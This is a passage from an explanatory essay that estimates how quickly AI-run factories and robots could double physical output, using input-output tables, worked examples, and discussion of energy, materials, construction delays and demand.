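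They still expect physical growth to start later than growth in AI, and to be slower at first. AI can learn office work from documents and recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. They also estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots take one to four years. Finally, a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI model takes to train.

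### Where the one-year figure comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The one they trust more compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, it would match the existing stock in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

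This leaves out the cost of labour, but they expect factories that run all night to make up for it. A bigger omission is everything outside manufacturing, such as the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on, which would also have to grow.

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it would do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

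But that price is based on factories that already exist and will last for many years. Doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories within weeks, at enormous cost, so they lengthen the estimate to one to two years. Using AI for design and management might then halve the cost of a robot and bring the estimate back to about a year.

Both results are rough. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years".

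### How a table of purchases gives a growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, AI Frontiers, 2026) covers the whole chain from mine to factory. Its estimate uses official US input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

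A small example shows how such a table gives a growth rate. Suppose an economy has only two industries. One mines ore and makes metal, and the other turns the metal into machines, including robots. All the numbers are invented:

| | To make 1 tonne of metal a year | To make 1 machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Metal used up | None | 2 tonnes |
| Machines needed in place | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Making 100 machines a year takes 200 tonnes of metal. The metal industry needs 100 machines to produce that much, and the machine industry needs 25, so the economy needs 125 machines. If a tenth of them wear out each year, 12.5 of the 100 new machines are replacements and 87.5 are additions. The stock of machines grows at 87.5/125, or 70% a year. Because new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the growth compounds during the year, and the stock doubles in ln(2)/0.7 years, or almost exactly one year.

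That rate requires the right mix of machines that make metal and machines that make more machines. If 50 of the 125 machines made metal, they would supply enough for only 50 new machines a year. Most of the machine industry would stand idle, and growth would fall to 30%.

For a real economy, Binder's calculation has the same structure:

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. For each unit of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment that must be in place. A computer finds the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate g, the fastest the economy can sustain. Vienneau (2014) points out in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* that this rate is finite even if labour costs nothing, because machines still need other machines and materials.

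Binder keeps the production methods of 2017 and replaces every worker with robots and computers. The robot costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds complications one at a time. In this table, each row includes the ones above it:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night |
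|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in installing equipment and buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming about half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes. Investing more would achieve little, because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

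Binder's result agrees with Forethought's estimate and is much better evidence that the physical arithmetic works. It can't show whether robots will be able to do the work, because Binder assumes they will.

### If some jobs still need people

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require it to reason about space and predict how things move. Binder considers the hardware less of a problem. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

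The hooks are good evidence against Brooks's argument about dexterity, since they show how much a capable mind can do with a crude hand. But robots would have to do every job in the chain, including repairing a crusher in a mine and wiring a new building, and nobody has shown that they can.

Slow or expensive robots would be a smaller problem than missing skills. When Binder assumes that robots are ten times as expensive and AI needs ten times as much computing, the doubling time with plants running day and night rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. That case would cover a robot that cost $150,000 and worked half as fast as Binder assumes.

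Binder calculates that if robots couldn't do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could all do the missing one. By then, AI would probably have learned it too. A 20-fold increase is a little over four doublings, so this is a strong reply if the missing task is easy to learn. But if the task is repairing high-voltage equipment, an accountant couldn't switch to it in a week, and output could grow only as fast as people could be trained.

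### Copying machines and buildings

The yearly doubling also depends on the economy already having the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output and basic metals nearly 7%, compared with about 1% and 0.6% in the US now.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take if consumption stayed at today's level. Doubling energy output would take 2.4 years with plants running day and night, or about four with realistic building delays. The next doubling would take about two more years. Repurposing existing buildings and equipment would save no more than a few months, because most are in use or are things like houses.

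Without building delays, the model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that the early years are broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's forecast of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The similarity supports Todd's view that robots building robots would make little difference at first, even though the model assumes robots can do everything.

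Long construction times slow growth but don't put a fixed limit on it. If a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders can start enough mines now for an economy eight times as large, but the equipment and materials they commit produce nothing until the mines open. In Binder's calculation, an average wait of two years for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. A two-year average wait corresponds to about four years of construction, because builders install many of the materials near the end.

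A shortage of one part could do more damage. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so chip makers could expand early to allow for long lead times. The commenter doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry enough, and thought chips might become the limit by the fourth doubling. Binder conceded that the model could miss a chip shortage within a larger industry.

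The model could hide a shortage of reducers in the same way, because each industry in the table averages many products. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* similarly commented that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturing back more than design has.

### Energy and materials

If poorer ore doubled the machines needed per tonne of metal in the two-industry example, the doubling time would rise from one year to two. The real effect would be much smaller for most metals, because mining is only about 1% of output.

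Copper is probably the most important metal. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would have to use ore with about half as much copper and would need twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, although motors would be about 30% larger and heavier.

Magnets are harder to replace. Dysprosium, which keeps them strong when hot, always occurs with other rare earths, so getting enough of it could mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in material and then storing or discarding the rest. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, a serious drawback in a robot's joints.

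Energy would slow growth more than metals would. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that quadrupling the economy would use most of the rest. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, even at the prices expected for 2030. A commenter objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive, so the real figure for solar would be higher.

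Better technology could eventually remove most of this delay. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system meant to be copied quickly, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, it would take about 10 days to generate the energy needed to build a replacement. Allowing for the factories that make it, the system could double in about 16 days.

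Nobody has built such a system, and it depends on a type of solar cell that isn't yet in large-scale production. World reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above today's power supply, unless engineers found new sources or changed the design. The 16-day limit applies only to the power supply. Binder thinks robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could take longer to copy.

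### Multiplying an unproven design

Input-output tables describe production methods that already work. No such record exists for a general-purpose robot, so Binder estimates its cost from the costs of machinery, electronics and cars. The calculation therefore applies only once engineers have solved problems like those Tesla still has with its robot's hands and gears.

Fast copying makes hidden faults harder to catch in time. Suppose a gear fails after two years of work. If the number of robots doubles every year, there will be four times as many by the time the first ones fail, or 16 times as many if it doubles every six months. All of them may have the same gear.

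Wear would be less serious than this suggests, because most of the robots would be young. If the number of robots doubled every year, only a quarter would be more than two years old, and the factories could replace those with a better version. A fault that stopped new robots from working would be much worse, because it could halt the factories that make the replacements. An owner could reduce that risk by keeping several designs in production, but would then need more kinds of parts.

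Robots that work only in closed factories also need much less safety evidence than robots that work in homes and hospitals. Those robots would still need millions of test hours without a harmful failure, no matter how quickly other robots built them.

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had designed a machine shop that could copy itself in about five weeks, mostly because everything in it was a fifth of its normal size. Many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, though the commenter listed ovens and electric motors among the exceptions. The idea may be sound, but the five-week figure is a calculation that will remain untested until somebody builds the shop and it makes a working copy.

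### Whether people would choose such fast growth

Yearly doubling requires people to reinvest nearly everything. Another commenter asked who would want so many goods: "who is buying a car every other day?" Someone replied that factories could keep building for other factories, or for an arms race. The first commenter agreed that this was possible but considered it a special case, not a normal extension of today's economy.

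Demand would probably last through the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, Binder relies more on competition to explain why growth would continue. If one country reinvested everything and an equally large rival reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. For the same reason, Binder expects a ban in one place to move the factories elsewhere.

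Competition could push countries in that direction, but that doesn't establish how many would go along. The introduction to a forum copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, includes the criticism that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

### What more capable AI could speed up

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months using only production methods that exist or once existed. Robot factories wouldn't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Because robot labour would be cheap, they could also use older methods that need more labour and less machinery, like those of a 1947 steel mill. And they could build less durable equipment, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment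 when the economy doubles every year.

The saving from less durable equipment is the least certain of these. Binder's upper estimate uses the AI model Claude's judgments about how far each kind of equipment could be simplified, which are not based on measurements.

The faster the economy grows, the more waiting matters. For an economy with a single industry, Binder's calculation gives:

g = k × e^(−gT)

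Here k is how much new equipment a unit of existing equipment produces in a year, T is the delay before new equipment starts work, and g is the growth rate. If k is 2 and the delay is six months, the economy doubles in about 7.3 months. If AI doubled k to 4, the doubling time would fall only to about 4.9 months. With no delay, doubling k would halve the doubling time.

AI could remove some delays almost entirely. Large power transformers take years to arrive, but most of that time is spent waiting in a queue. Making one takes about three months. Permits and planning could also go faster if governments allowed it. Binder thinks robots that work around the clock could build a factory in three to six months.

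Other delays come from physics or chemistry:

| Step | What AI could shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Building a factory | Design, scheduling and gaps between crews | Concrete has to harden, and precast parts now take about two weeks to cure |
| Making advanced chips | Finding the causes of defects | A wafer now takes about 90 days, which Binder assumes could fall to 30 |
| Training in simulation | Writing simulators and choosing what to vary | Someone or something has to measure real objects and try the policy on a real robot |
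| Testing for wear | Choosing loads and spotting early damage | 5,000 hours of use take nearly seven months without a break |
| Testing for safety | Finding dangerous situations to simulate | Robots have to meet situations that nobody thought of |

Engineers can shorten a wear test by running a part hotter or under heavier loads, but they then have to show that the part fails the same way it would in normal use. A larger fleet wouldn't shorten a wear test, though it would speed up the search for rare failures.

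AI could also speed up development by reducing the number of attempts. If engineers need 20 versions to get a robot hand right and better AI needs only four (invented numbers), development is five times faster even if each trial takes as long as before. This may be the largest gain for robots, because so much of their development is trial and error.

### Signs that the loop has started

The clearest sign that robots were doing more of the work of building robots would be a fall in the human labour needed per robot, including labour at parts suppliers. Agility's plans for RoboFab imply about 100 hours of human work per robot, excluding suppliers. Labour per robot would fall if, for example, output kept doubling while the total number of people making robots and their parts stayed the same. Conventional automation could have the same effect for a while, so it would also matter whether general-purpose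 robots were doing jobs that people used to do, especially maintenance and setting up new production lines.

Few humanoids have gone to manufacturers of any kind so far. A loop in which robots build robots would need them in the plants that make reducers, motors and machine tools, and eventually in mines and on building sites.

Economic statistics would change too. In Binder's model, machinery and metals output doubles within months, construction takes longer and electricity is slowest. Orders for machine tools would therefore surge well before electricity supply did. Machinery prices would rise at first, and factories might hire more people. But an ordinary investment boom would have much the same effects, so these signs would mean little unless the labour needed per robot was also falling.
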